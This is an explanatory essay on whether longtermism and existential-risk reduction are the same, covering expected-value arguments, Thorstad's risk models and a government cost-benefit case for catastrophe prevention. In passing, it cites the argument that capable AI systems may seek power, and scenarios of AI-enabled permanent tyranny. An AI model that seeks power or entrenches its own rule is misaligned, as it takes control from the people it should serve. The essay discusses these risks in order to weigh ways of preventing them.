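# Longtermism and existential-risk reduction: whether they are the same thing, and what motivates the people who work on existential risk

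## What the two terms mean and how they came to be joined

Longtermism is the moral view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key priority of our time. Existential-risk reduction is the practical work of trying to prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics, disasters from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and other events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A person can hold the moral view but doubt that anyone can do much about these disasters, or spend a career trying to prevent them without holding the view. The two are easy to confuse because many of the same people and organisations support both.

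### The vocabulary of disaster

An *existential risk* is the risk of an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord sorts such events by the permanent state they leave behind: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world that keeps its civilisation in a terrible form it cannot escape. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), Hilary Greaves gives an example of the last kind, in which an oppressive regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world. The takeover need not kill anyone, but most people who live afterwards live badly.

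*Extinction risk* is narrower, covering only the risk that every human dies. A large asteroid impact is the standard example. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom estimated that an asteroid would have to be more than 1 km across, and probably 3 to 10 km, to cause extinction, and that a body of at least 1 km hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years.

A *global catastrophe* kills a large share of humanity, which may then recover. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, set the threshold at 5 billion deaths and count a full-scale nuclear war among the events that would meet it. They cite Ord's estimates that the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years is about 5%, and that the chance of a nuclear war that destroys humanity's long-term potential is about 0.1%. On these estimates, only about one full-scale nuclear war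 in fifty would be an existential catastrophe. Humanity would recover from the rest, though it might need many millennia.

Some people use "existential risk" more narrowly. An American statute of December 2022, now part of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, defines it as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", which excludes permanent tyranny. Many people in the field use the term the same way, probably because "existential" and "extinction" sound so alike.

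### People who might never exist

How bad extinction would be, beyond the deaths themselves, depends on one's view of people who could have lived but never do. The *total view* is that an outcome is better, other things equal, the more well-being it contains, including that of additional people. The *person-affecting view* is that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway.

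Suppose a couple could have a third child who would have a happy life, and the rest of the family would be neither better nor worse off. On the total view, the outcome with the child is better because it contains one more good life. On the person-affecting view, it is no better, because nobody is worse off if the couple stop at two.

If an asteroid killed all eight billion people alive, their deaths would count on either view. On the total view, the loss would also include everyone who would have lived later, and that number could be enormous. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's page *Longtermism*, future people will outnumber present people ten thousand to one if humanity keeps its present size and lasts a million years, as a typical mammalian species does. The eight billion deaths would then be a tiny part of the loss on the total view.

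Greaves warns that it is much less clear what a person-affecting theorist should think about extinction, and that some people, such as those who give very strong priority to reducing suffering, may not think early extinction is bad at all. Even they would probably regard the permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe.

### How the terms were joined

The two terms are linked partly by their definitions. Bostrom classified risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. In this scheme, having a car stolen is a personal, endurable risk, while a fatal crash is a personal, terminal one. Existential risks are global and terminal. They could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not count, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. Whether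 a risk is existential therefore depends on whether the damage would be permanent, which one cannot judge without looking far ahead.

Ord makes the same point more briefly, defining an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted by Convergence Analysis in *Are existential risks just about humanity?*). Greaves explains that philosophers class an event as an existential catastrophe mainly because of its effect on the whole of the future. If they counted only the harm contained in the event itself, the standard examples would not qualify.

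The concept of existential risk included the long term from the start, but for years the moral outlook behind it had no agreed name. People spoke of those "interested in x-risk reduction". The philosopher William MacAskill proposed "longtermism" in 2017, partly because the older label was clumsy and partly because listeners thought it referred only to extinction. He now distinguishes longtermism from a strong version, on which influencing the long-term future is *the* key priority of our time. It still irritates some people that the name came after the work. *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum from about 2025, asks for one promising and practical idea that longtermists first put forward under that name, which rules out work on existential risk because it came earlier.

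Ord linked the newer term, longtermism, to existential risk with an argument that the Centre for Effective Altruism reproduces. If people alive today can prevent an existential catastrophe, they can do something whose good effects last through the whole future, and no later generation can do it for them. If future people also matter just as much as present ones, the result is an ethic especially concerned with the long-term effects of what we do, which Ord called longtermism. William MacAskill's website presents the reasoning in the opposite order, starting with concern for the long term and arriving at existential risk as a particular focus, with lasting changes in humanity's values as another way to help. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, offers readers of its page *Longtermism* a free copy of Ord's book on existential risk.

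By 2022 funders were also using the label. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, Scott Alexander (2022) cited the Long-Term Future Fund; the FTX Future Fund, which promised to improve "humanity's long-term prospects"; and MacAskill's forthcoming book *What We Owe the Future*. All three were part of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to the movement, thought the branding was a mistake.

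### The case against the label

Alexander thought the usual longtermist pitch was a poor way to raise the alarm about dangers that could kill the listener, because it opened by asking people whether they valued their descendants in the year 30,000 as much as themselves. The central "longtermist" cause was AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. The forecast people in the field usually cited, a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, so a reader under fifty could expect to live to see it. If the pessimists were right, unaligned AI might kill that reader and, in Alexander's phrase, "everyone you know". Most of the pandemic and nuclear projects that the two funds supported were also aimed at disasters in the next ten to thirty years.

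He also claimed that careful short-term and long-term thinking rarely lead to different actions. He allowed exceptions, such as a longtermist paying to raise economic growth by 0.01% a year, since the gain compounds over centuries, or trying to shift a civilisation's values slowly. But he rarely saw longtermists do such things unless they also had nearer-term effects, because most longtermists expected AI to transform or end civilisation within a hundred years.

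Alexander also constructed a case where longtermists must disagree with people who count only those alive at the time. Suppose a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or buy a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people then alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the first option is worth 100 million lives, and so is the second. Someone who counts only those people will be indifferent, but a longtermist also counts all the generations that the war would prevent, and easily chooses the second option. However, Alexander had to assume an impossible anti-poverty programme to make the two options equal. With realistic numbers, he argued, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 present lives, and effective global-health charities could save that many for about $30 million. He thought $30 million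 spent on existential risk would probably reduce the chance of apocalypse by a good deal more than one in a million.

He gave no estimate to support that last step, and the agreement between the two camps depends on it. If the money achieves less than he assumed, a donor who counts only living people should give it to the health charities, while a longtermist may still give it to existential-risk reduction.

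In the same year, Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who does not really identify as a longtermist, proposed simplifying the argument. He held that most of what effective altruists want to conclude about careers follows if either AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime or engineered or natural pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance of doing so. In a population of eight billion, those chances amount to 80 million and 8 million expected deaths.

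On AI, he argued that because evolution produced general intelligence under severe constraints, engineers can plausibly match and exceed it. He added that specifying the right objective for such a system is notoriously hard, and that a system that plans well and understands its situation may have an incentive to seek power, whatever its objective. He put the risk at 10–20%, with high uncertainty. On pandemics, he started from COVID-19, which had killed some 15 million people, and asked readers to imagine it with the 30% lethality of smallpox. He noted that laboratories already modify viruses to spread more easily, and that some DNA-synthesis companies might not stop a customer who ordered smallpox. He doubted that a pathogen could kill everyone, but thought that one that killed 99% of people might lead to extinction.

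Nanda knew that the argument also depends on a premise about risk, that it makes sense to spend heavily against a disaster that will probably never come. In support, he noted that nobody would accept bridges or aircraft with a failure rate of 0.1%. He also admitted that if a reader rejects his probabilities, the moral claims he wanted to leave out may become much more important. Commenters objected that a 1% risk shows that a problem is large, but not that anyone has a good plan for reducing it. Nanda conceded this point about tractability. The omission is serious because some people in both fields believe that careless work makes matters worse.

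In *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2022) argued that the case for reducing AI risk depends on a disputed empirical claim rather than on unusual values. Effective altruists first became known for challenging people's values. They argued that a donor in Baltimore should care about people in Burundi as well as about the local aquarium, and nobody disputed that Burundi was poorer. With AI, the very controversial claim is the empirical one, that current research could lead to human extinction within twenty to forty years. Adding that "we should try really hard to stop that" makes it no more controversial. Yglesias imagined someone studying bed nets who discovers a new malaria parasite likely to wipe out humanity within the lifespan of people now alive. That person would need to convince others that the parasite is real, and the worldview that led to the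 study would hardly matter.

The parasite example is a good argument that somebody should act, but a weaker one for how much anybody should give up to do so. The forecaster Eli Lifland had examined arguments like these and concluded that existential risk comes out as the top priority only if one counts future people. Yglesias replied that the whole idea of prioritising here is "a little bit fake". He could write only so many columns about AI before they became tedious, while his newsletter could give 10% of its subscription revenue to global health without getting in the way of anything else. That may well be true of a columnist, but a young scientist who must choose between working on malaria and pandemic defence does face the trade-off.

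MacAskill answered Alexander in a comment under the essay. He agreed that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next twenty years. But he doubted that the two camps agree on what is best to do, and thought any agreement would be fragile. He argued that people should promote their goals and be wary of promoting only the current means to them. If AI progress slowed and the near-term danger receded, those who had joined out of fear for their own lives would have no reason to move on to the next-best longtermist project. He also disputed the marketing advice, citing message tests by the research group Rethink Priorities in which the educated public responded about equally well to longtermism and existential risk.

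### When a disaster happens and why it matters

Much of this exchange conflates the question of when a disaster would happen with the question of which of its effects make it bad.

If an engineered pandemic could kill everyone five years from now, a longtermist might work full time on preventing it for the sake of the million years that might otherwise follow, while a colleague does identical work for the sake of her children. Shulman and Thornley give both reasons at the start of their paper, saying that such a catastrophe could kill billions of people and could cause extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. If the pandemic were expected in 2500 instead, only the longtermist would still have his reason to work on it. A near date therefore gives people who care only about the living a reason to act, without weakening the longtermist's. Yglesias observes that self-described longtermists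 expect trouble from AI within decades, but that is a fact about their forecasts, and we can't infer their ethics from it.

Alexander's two labels therefore do not capture the contrast he wanted either, because "existential risk" refers to the long-term future as much as "longtermism" does. He wanted to talk about the danger of human extinction soon, and neither term quite describes that.

The two reasons lead to different judgments about some disasters. Yglesias recalls the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of a nuclear war that kills 99.9% of humanity with one that kills everybody. The second is slightly worse to a person who counts only the living, but vastly worse to a longtermist, because the roughly eight million survivors of the first war (Yglesias's figure of 70 million is a slip) could rebuild, and their descendants could go on for thousands of years. A warning that you and everyone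 you know might die fits the permanent tyranny even less well. MacAskill thinks a large part of the future's expected value is at stake in a case of this sort, in which engineers solve the alignment problem and somebody then uses AI to entrench bad values.

That leaves three questions, which need different kinds of evidence. Can a person consistently accept either idea and reject the other? Do the two ideas imply the same actions, given the actual risks and the cost of reducing them? Which of the two motivates the people who work on existential risk?

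## Weak and strong longtermism, and what each implies

MacAskill distinguishes weak longtermism, usually just called longtermism, which treats future generations as *a* key moral priority, from strong longtermism, which treats them as *the* key priority. Suppose a government greatly increases its spending on pandemic defence for the sake of people centuries from now, but still spends far more on hospitals for its present citizens. A weak longtermist could accept this, but a strong longtermist could accept it only if the hospitals were also the best investment in the far future.

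In his comment on *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, MacAskill explained why he promotes the weaker view. It claims less, so he is more confident of it and less likely to find out in ten years that he has been spreading a mistake. He also thinks the choice makes little practical difference, because both views imply the same actions most of the time "on the current margin", meaning while the world does as little for the far future as it does now. Once the obvious projects were well funded, the two views would differ on whether to do more. Philosophers have adopted the weaker wording too. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, define longtermism as the view that the long-term future is "a key moral priority", and Thorstad is a prominent critic of the strong version.

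Weak longtermism needs fairly modest premises: future people matter, there may be a lot of them, and we can help them. Strong longtermism requires comparing helping them with everything else we could do, so it depends on estimates of how much good each option would do.

### The argument for strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, limit their thesis to the most important decisions people face, such as how a society or a donor should divide money between causes, or which career a graduate should choose. They argue that in those decisions, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They count everything from about 100 years after a decision as the far future, and they judge options by expected value, which weights each possible result by its probability.

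Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as a rough upper limit on how much good money can do in the near future. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated that bednets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. Greaves and MacAskill therefore need to find at least one option that does many times more good than this after the first century.

Greaves and MacAskill start by estimating how many people there will be. Ten billion people a century for a million years comes to 100 trillion, or 10¹⁴. They call this their restricted estimate because it assumes no space settlement or conscious digital minds. Their low estimate is 10¹⁸ and their main one 10²⁴. These estimates are much larger because an expected number is an average over possible futures, and a few enormous futures dominate the average. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected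 number, while a 1% chance of a trillion people a century for 100 million years multiplies the restricted estimate by a hundred. Greaves and MacAskill also work through the smaller estimates because they sympathise with readers who don't want the whole case to depend on small chances of speculative futures.

Greaves and MacAskill give a benefit the same weight whenever it occurs. They concede that their argument would fail with even a modest rate of pure time preference, a discount on future well-being just because it is in the future. At 1% a year, one life today would count as much as about 20,000 lives a thousand years from now. Nearly all moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting, but economists are more divided. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey in which 38% of economists who specialise in the subject agreed with a zero rate.

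Treating all dates alike does not settle the dispute between the total view and the person-affecting view, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that the argument from extinction may depend on how that dispute is resolved. They therefore add a case in which a large population exists either way and only the quality of its lives differs. In their version of the permanent tyranny, a dictator conquers the world with superintelligent AI and then hands power to a system that shares his ideology. Preventing this would be good under many person-affecting theories.

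The dictator also illustrates their last premise, that some present actions have effects that endure. The effects of our actions usually become harder to foresee as time passes, and if they fade quickly enough, the near future will matter most. Greaves and MacAskill look for exceptions in what they call persistent states, which the world would stay in for an extremely long time once it entered them. Extinction is the clearest example, because humans would almost certainly not evolve again. Rule by an AI system could be another, since software does not age and can copy itself indefinitely. If we can change the probability that the world ends up in one such state instead of a better one, the expected effect lasts as long as the state does.

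They estimate how many lives, or benefits as valuable as saving lives, $100 buys:

| Use of $100 | If 10²⁴ future people | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

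On the restricted estimate, asteroid detection saves far fewer lives per dollar than bednets, and pandemic work saves roughly as many. Only AI safety clearly saves more, and its figures have the least evidence behind them. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would avert at least 1% of that risk. The 0.1% is well below the 1–10% they report as typical of expert judgment. The 1% is their own estimate, and they say no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide such estimates. If both numbers were 0.001%, AI safety would save only 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bednets. They consider that combination unreasonable, but admit that the issue is contentious. They also say that neglect is crucial to the argument. When they wrote, the only major foundation focused on AI risk was spending less than $30 million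 a year on it.

### Best outcomes and obligations

The argument so far is about which options have the best expected results, which philosophers call an *axiological* question. Whether anyone ought to choose them is a *deontic* question, and the answers can differ. For example, most people think it would be wrong to kill a healthy person for organs that would save five others, even though more people would survive.

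Greaves and MacAskill connect the two with an argument about stakes. They think people ought to choose something close to the best option when a great deal is at stake, the best option breaks no serious moral rule, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. They compare this to lying to save a friend's life, and to wartime, when people lose much of their ordinary freedom to put themselves first. A donor who has already decided how much to give away violates nobody's rights by choosing AI safety over bednets, and spends no more money. But when the argument is applied to how much to give in total, it invites the objection that longtermism demands extreme sacrifice.

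In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the principle that when the stakes are high, moral constraints and personal freedoms become insignificant and we ought simply to do whatever is best. He also appeals to the non-identity problem. What we do now affects who will be born, so people who later live in a worse world could not complain that we had made them worse off, because they would not have existed if we had acted differently.

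Greaves and MacAskill answer that climate policy also changes who will be born, and that governments clearly ought to act on climate change anyway. This is a good reason to think we owe future people something, but it does not show that we owe them the best option available. A reader could therefore accept every figure in the table and still deny that anyone is obliged to act on them.

### Minimal and expansive longtermism

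Even on the axiological question, the usual argument supports less than many longtermists believe. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) distinguish *minimal longtermism*, which the argument supports, from *expansive longtermism*, which people often take away from it. Minimal longtermism is the claim that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources to existential risks from technology, for reasons concerning the far future. Expansive longtermism adds that there are many other ways to improve the far future, that effects on it are the main difference between good and bad options in nearly all decisions, and that both of these claims would remain true for decades even if humanity devoted more than half of world GDP to the far future.

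Minimal longtermism differs from weak longtermism because it allows the far future to outweigh everything else, though only in a small class of decisions. A minimal longtermist may think that the far future settles whether a foundation should fund AI safety or bednets, but has no bearing on a transport minister's plans for a city. The minister has no power to give the transport budget to AI researchers, so the usual argument for prioritising the far future does not apply.

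Greaves and Tarsney do not decide whether expansive longtermism is true. Apart from reducing technological risk, they are most hopeful about investing money for altruists to spend far in the future and about promoting space settlement. They are very uncertain about attempts to improve humanity's values permanently, because huge numbers of people have been trying to change those values in different directions for thousands of years, and nothing obvious would make an improvement last.

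Greaves and Tarsney also show that the best level of spending on existential risk depends heavily on the size of the longtermist advantage. Suppose that the world now spends 0.001% of its GDP on existential risk and that each doubling of the budget does the same amount of good. If an extra dollar spent this way now does ten times as much good as a dollar given to someone in extreme poverty, the best level of spending is about 0.25% of world GDP. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best level is about 71%. Greaves and Tarsney have the impression that some longtermists believe the ratio is at most ten, while others put it at 10,000 or more.

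If reducing technological risk is the only way to improve the far future significantly, Greaves and Tarsney think it would be "equally true and more informative" to describe the priority as technological risk. Hopeless projects may then get undeserved credit from sharing the label "longtermism".

### One chance in a million

A programme that reduced the chance of human extinction this century by one in a million would save 8,000 expected lives if only the eight billion people now alive count. If 10¹⁴ future people count equally, it would save 100 million expected lives. Its cost and chance of success are the same in both calculations, so the 12,500-fold difference comes entirely from whom we count.

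This estimate depends on the moral premise that it would be a loss if these people never existed. Someone who rejects that premise would value the programme at 8,000 lives, however large the future might be. Counting future and present lives equally matters much less than one might expect. If each future life counted for only a thousandth of a present one, the programme would still be worth another 100,000 present lives, because there could be so many future lives.

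The larger figure also depends on an empirical assumption about how long humanity will last. At ten billion lives a century, it would take a million years for 10¹⁴ people to live. Anyone who credits the programme with 100 million lives therefore assumes that humanity can expect to last about that long if it survives this century.

### What if the danger continues?

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) argues that this assumption fits badly with the belief that existential risk is high. He accepts the total view and expected value for the sake of argument, so that his conclusion can persuade longtermists who hold both. His simplest model, which he credits to Ord, gives every century the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction, and assumes that nothing of value comes after extinction.

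Humanity survives this century with probability 1−*r*, this century and the next with probability (1−*r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

*v*(1−*r*) + *v*(1−*r*)² + *v*(1−*r*)³ + … = *v*(1−*r*)/*r*.

Each term is the previous one multiplied by 1−*r*, so the series adds up to its first term divided by 1−(1−*r*), which is *r*. The whole future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

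Now suppose that someone removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risk alone. This century's risk falls from *r* to (1−*f*)*r*, so the chance of surviving it rises by *fr*. Survival secures the value of this century, *v*, plus the expected value of all later centuries, *v*(1−*r*)/*r*. Those add up to *v*/*r*. The gain is

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*,

which agrees with Thorstad's own proof.

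The value of removing a tenth of this century's risk does not depend on how high the risk is. When the risk is higher, removing a tenth of it is more likely to save humanity, but the future we save is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century. If we instead reduce the risk by a fixed absolute amount, such as one in a million, a pessimist should value the reduction less than an optimist does. It is worth a hundred times more when the risk per century is 0.2% than when it is 20%.

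A constant risk of extinction works much like a discount rate. It lowers the expected value of distant centuries because humanity may never reach them, even if the people in them matter just as much. A risk of 20% per century has roughly the effect of discounting by 0.2% a year.

If we assume ten billion lives a century and a constant 20% risk per century in the one-in-a-million example, surviving this century secures an expected 50 billion lives. The programme then saves 50,000 lives in expectation, about six times the figure for present people alone. It would save the full 100 million only if the constant risk were about 0.01% per century. Ord puts the risk for this century at one in six, so he cannot expect similar danger in every century and still expect a future of 10¹⁴ people.

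His way out is to say that the danger will pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation becomes able to destroy itself before it learns restraint. Thorstad models this by keeping risk at *r* for a number of centuries and then lowering it permanently. Applying his formula to ten billion lives a century gives the following values for the programme:

| Risk per century | Expected lives saved by a one-in-a-million reduction now |
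|---|---|
| 20% forever | 50,000 |
| 20% for 50 centuries, then 0.01% | about 50,000 |
| 20% for 10 centuries, then 0.01% | about 13 million |
| 20% for 2 centuries, then 0.01% | about 80 million |

So the longtermist advantage depends on how soon the danger falls and how far. If a 20% risk per century lasts for fifty centuries, the chance of surviving them all is about one in 70,000, and it hardly matters how safe the world would be afterwards. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this for a weekend and should spend a great deal on surviving it. The other faces it for a year, will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

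The level of later risk matters just as much. With a two-century period of danger, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries under the formula if risk later falls to 0.1%, and 160 centuries if it falls to 0.01%. Thorstad's table gives the same results, although his text at one point pairs the 160 figure with 0.1%.

### Replies to the model

Thorstad allows for the possibility that later centuries may be worth more than this one, but growth alone does little to strengthen a pessimist's case for reducing risk. At a constant 20% risk per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half a century if value grows steadily, 4.5 centuries if it grows with the square of time, and about 60 if it grows with the cube. Cubic growth might occur if humanity spread through space in every direction at a constant speed, a scenario Thorstad takes from Tarsney. The expansion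 would have to begin soon, however, because at 20% risk humanity is unlikely to survive more than a few centuries. At 0.2% risk, cubic growth makes the same reduction worth about 75 million centuries, so growth greatly strengthens the case for people who were already optimistic about survival.

Perhaps we could also reduce risk in later centuries by founding lasting institutions. But if the risk is 20% per century, an action that cut it by a tenth in every century forever would be worth only five-ninths of a century, while a 90% cut would be worth 45 centuries.

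The remaining claim is that risk will soon fall, by itself or with our help. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, for instance by acting more as a single body. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting the world would multiply such a country's reasons to prevent extinction by at most twenty, far too little for the drop in risk that Ord needs. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as societies grow richer they will spend more on safety, because extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but objects that Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence or an engineered virus that travellers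 could carry.

These are reasonable doubts, but Thorstad sets aside the argument many people in the field would make first, that a sufficiently capable AI system might manage the other risks and end the period of danger. He says the issue is too large for his paper, which is fair, but the omission matters because many longtermists expect AI to either transform civilisation or end it within a hundred years. Greaves and MacAskill already assume in their AI scenarios that a regime could last as long as civilisation.

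A longtermist can also answer without being confident that risk will fall. Suppose she gives a 99% chance to a constant 20% risk and only a 1% chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%. The one-in-a-million programme is then worth about 850,000 expected lives, still a hundred times the figure for present people. A small chance of a very large future raises the average greatly, as it did for the expected number of future people. Thorstad shows that the arguments for falling risk are weak, but they hardly seem weak enough to justify odds much longer than a hundred to one against it.

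Nobody knows how to check a number like that 1%, and nearly all of the 850,000 comes from it. Greaves and Tarsney suggest that we might start out fairly confident that any given choice hardly changes humanity's long-term prospects, and let speculative estimates shift that view only a little. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that correcting three common errors in the calculations also puts the value of existential-risk work well below leading estimates. Strong longtermism may well survive these objections, but its advantage over other priorities then depends on a poorly supported forecast about future safety as well as on the moral importance of future people.

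### Which version does existential-risk work need?

Existential-risk work can be worth doing even if both weak and strong longtermism are false. The value of saving the 8,000 present lives in the example does not depend on how long humanity lasts, whether unborn people count, or whether risk later falls. Thorstad allows that some projects may be cost-effective enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today, and says that his arguments do little against those projects. In Pierson and Gibert's podcast episode *David Thorstad*, he credits effective altruists with warning about pandemics before COVID-19, though he doubts that existential risk is very high. He distinguishes whether such work is beneficial from whether it is the best thing to do, and thinks that preventing malaria might be better.

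Weak longtermism gives people a further reason to work on existential risk, but doesn't settle how that work ranks against everything else. Minimal longtermism is closer to what funders of AI safety and pandemic defence recommend. But its definition includes concern for the far future as the reason, and a person can accept the recommendation for a different reason. Expansive longtermism is unnecessary, since people can work on pandemics without a theory that also covers everyday decisions.

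The claim that existential-risk work is far better than any alternative requires something like strong longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill cautiously estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that saves 80,000 of them in expectation, at $12,500 each. Bednets save a life for about a third of that. On those figures, a donor who chooses AI safety over bednets must either be counting people who do not yet exist or believe that the risk is higher, or easier to reduce, than Greaves and MacAskill assumed.

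## The cost-benefit case that counts only people alive today

A donor can compare AI safety with bednets, which save a life for about $4,000. A rich government usually compares a safety programme with other ways of protecting its own citizens, such as road safety and clean-air rules, on which it will spend millions of dollars per life saved. By that standard, work on nuclear war, pandemics and AI may be worth paying for even if future generations do not count. This is the *present-generation case* for reducing existential risk.

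### What a government will pay to save a life

The *value of a statistical life* is the amount a government considers worth spending to prevent one expected death. Officials estimate it from what people pay to avoid small risks of death, often around one in 10,000 over a year, rather than from what anyone would pay to escape certain death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

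Shulman and Thornley explain that European agencies tend to ask people directly what they would pay, while American agencies mostly look at how much more people earn in dangerous jobs. Sales of smoke alarms and bicycle helmets offer similar evidence. An agency then multiplies the value of a statistical life by the number of deaths it expects a new rule to prevent, discounts future costs and benefits, and compares them. Executive orders have required American agencies to do this for major regulations since the Reagan administration, and courts have struck down some rules because the agency did not adequately consider the result.

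These figures come from the trade-offs people already make between their own money and their own safety. A government can therefore use them to decide how much to spend on reducing catastrophic risk without relying on a theory about future generations.

### Shulman's 2021 argument

The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, whom Shulman and Thornley name as a precedent, applied this kind of reasoning to the end of the world in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), well before anyone used the word "longtermism". Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a short version in a podcast interview, *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021). He argued that American agencies would spend up to $4 million to save a citizen's life, so the death of all Americans would be a loss of about $1,300 trillion. If Ord is right that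 the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century is one in six, removing a hundredth of that risk would be worth about $2.2 trillion to the United States. Shulman thought that far less money, spent well, could achieve this.

The $4 million is low compared with the Department of Transportation's figures, but a century is too long for a case that counts only people alive today. Most of the people a catastrophe in 2110 would kill are not yet born, so the $2.2 trillion includes many lives that a strict version of the argument would exclude. Shulman and Thornley later dealt with this by looking only ten years ahead and calculating how much of the benefit goes to people already alive.

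### The calculation for the United States

Shulman and Thornley begin with three of Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from an engineered pandemic, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. They assume that any of these would kill at least 5 billion people. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

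0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.83,

which leaves a 17% risk of a global catastrophe. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1.85% a decade, because 0.9815¹⁰ is also about 0.83. A catastrophe of this size would kill at least five people in every nine, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one during the decade. Shulman and Thornley call this about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident, though the 41,000 road deaths a year that they cite make it nearer eight times.

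They then outline a ten-year programme for the US government. It would fund better protective equipment, prototype vaccines against the most threatening virus families, safer laboratories, and a "Nucleic Acid Observatory" to test waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. It would also fund nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety and governance. The listed costs total $319.6 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. About 94% of the listed money is for measures against pandemics. At most $10 billion, or 3%, is for AI, although AI accounts for more than half of the estimated risk.

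Shulman and Thornley assume that the programme would lower the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points. The rest of the calculation is multiplication:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death (five-ninths of 0.1 points) | about 0.055 points |
| Expected American lives saved, in a population of 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after ten years of discounting at 7% | $646 billion |
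| Part that goes to Americans already alive in 2025 (about 80%) | $517 billion |
| Cost of the programme | $400 billion |

They chose cautious numbers throughout. The $7 million is the bottom of the official range, and 7% is the highest discount rate that the White House's regulatory office tells agencies to use. They assume the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end. They also leave out the smaller disasters the programme would prevent, as well as foreigners, who make up about 96% of the 5 million people it would save in expectation.

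Their own best guess is that the programme would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. At $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, that reduction would be worth about $8 trillion to Americans, or twenty times the programme's cost.

The result is much closer under a stricter standard from medicine, where health economists often judge a treatment by what it costs to add one year of life in full health. At $100,000 per year of life, and with the cautious 0.1-point cut, the programme is worth $412 billion and barely passes. At the older threshold of $50,000, it would be worth half as much and would fail as a whole. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 threshold has no principled basis and has lagged behind inflation and incomes since the mid-1990s. They also believe that many parts of the programme would pass even at that threshold.

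### How much the programme has to achieve

The 17% risk appears nowhere in the table. The benefit depends on how many points the programme takes off the risk, and that number is a judgement which nobody has measured. Counting only Americans already alive, the programme breaks even if it cuts the decade's risk by

0.1 × 400/517 ≈ 0.077 percentage points,

or about one chance in 1,300. If children born during the decade count as well, 0.062 points is enough. With the higher value of life and the lower discount rate, the break-even cut for people already alive is only about 0.03 points.

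Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate by imagining a huge number of worlds that match what we know about ours, and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. If their risk estimate of 1.85% is right, about 24 out of 1,300 such worlds would suffer a global catastrophe within ten years, and the programme has to save one of them. That doesn't seem much to expect from $400 billion. But if the true risk were 0.2%, only two or three of the 1,300 worlds would be in danger, and saving one would be a considerable achievement.

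If the programme cut the risk by just 0.01 points, it would fail the cost-benefit test even with the more generous value of life and discount rate. A package that passes can also include parts that would fail on their own. For instance, Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about the likely effects of their nuclear proposals, so some of the money spent on them may achieve nothing.

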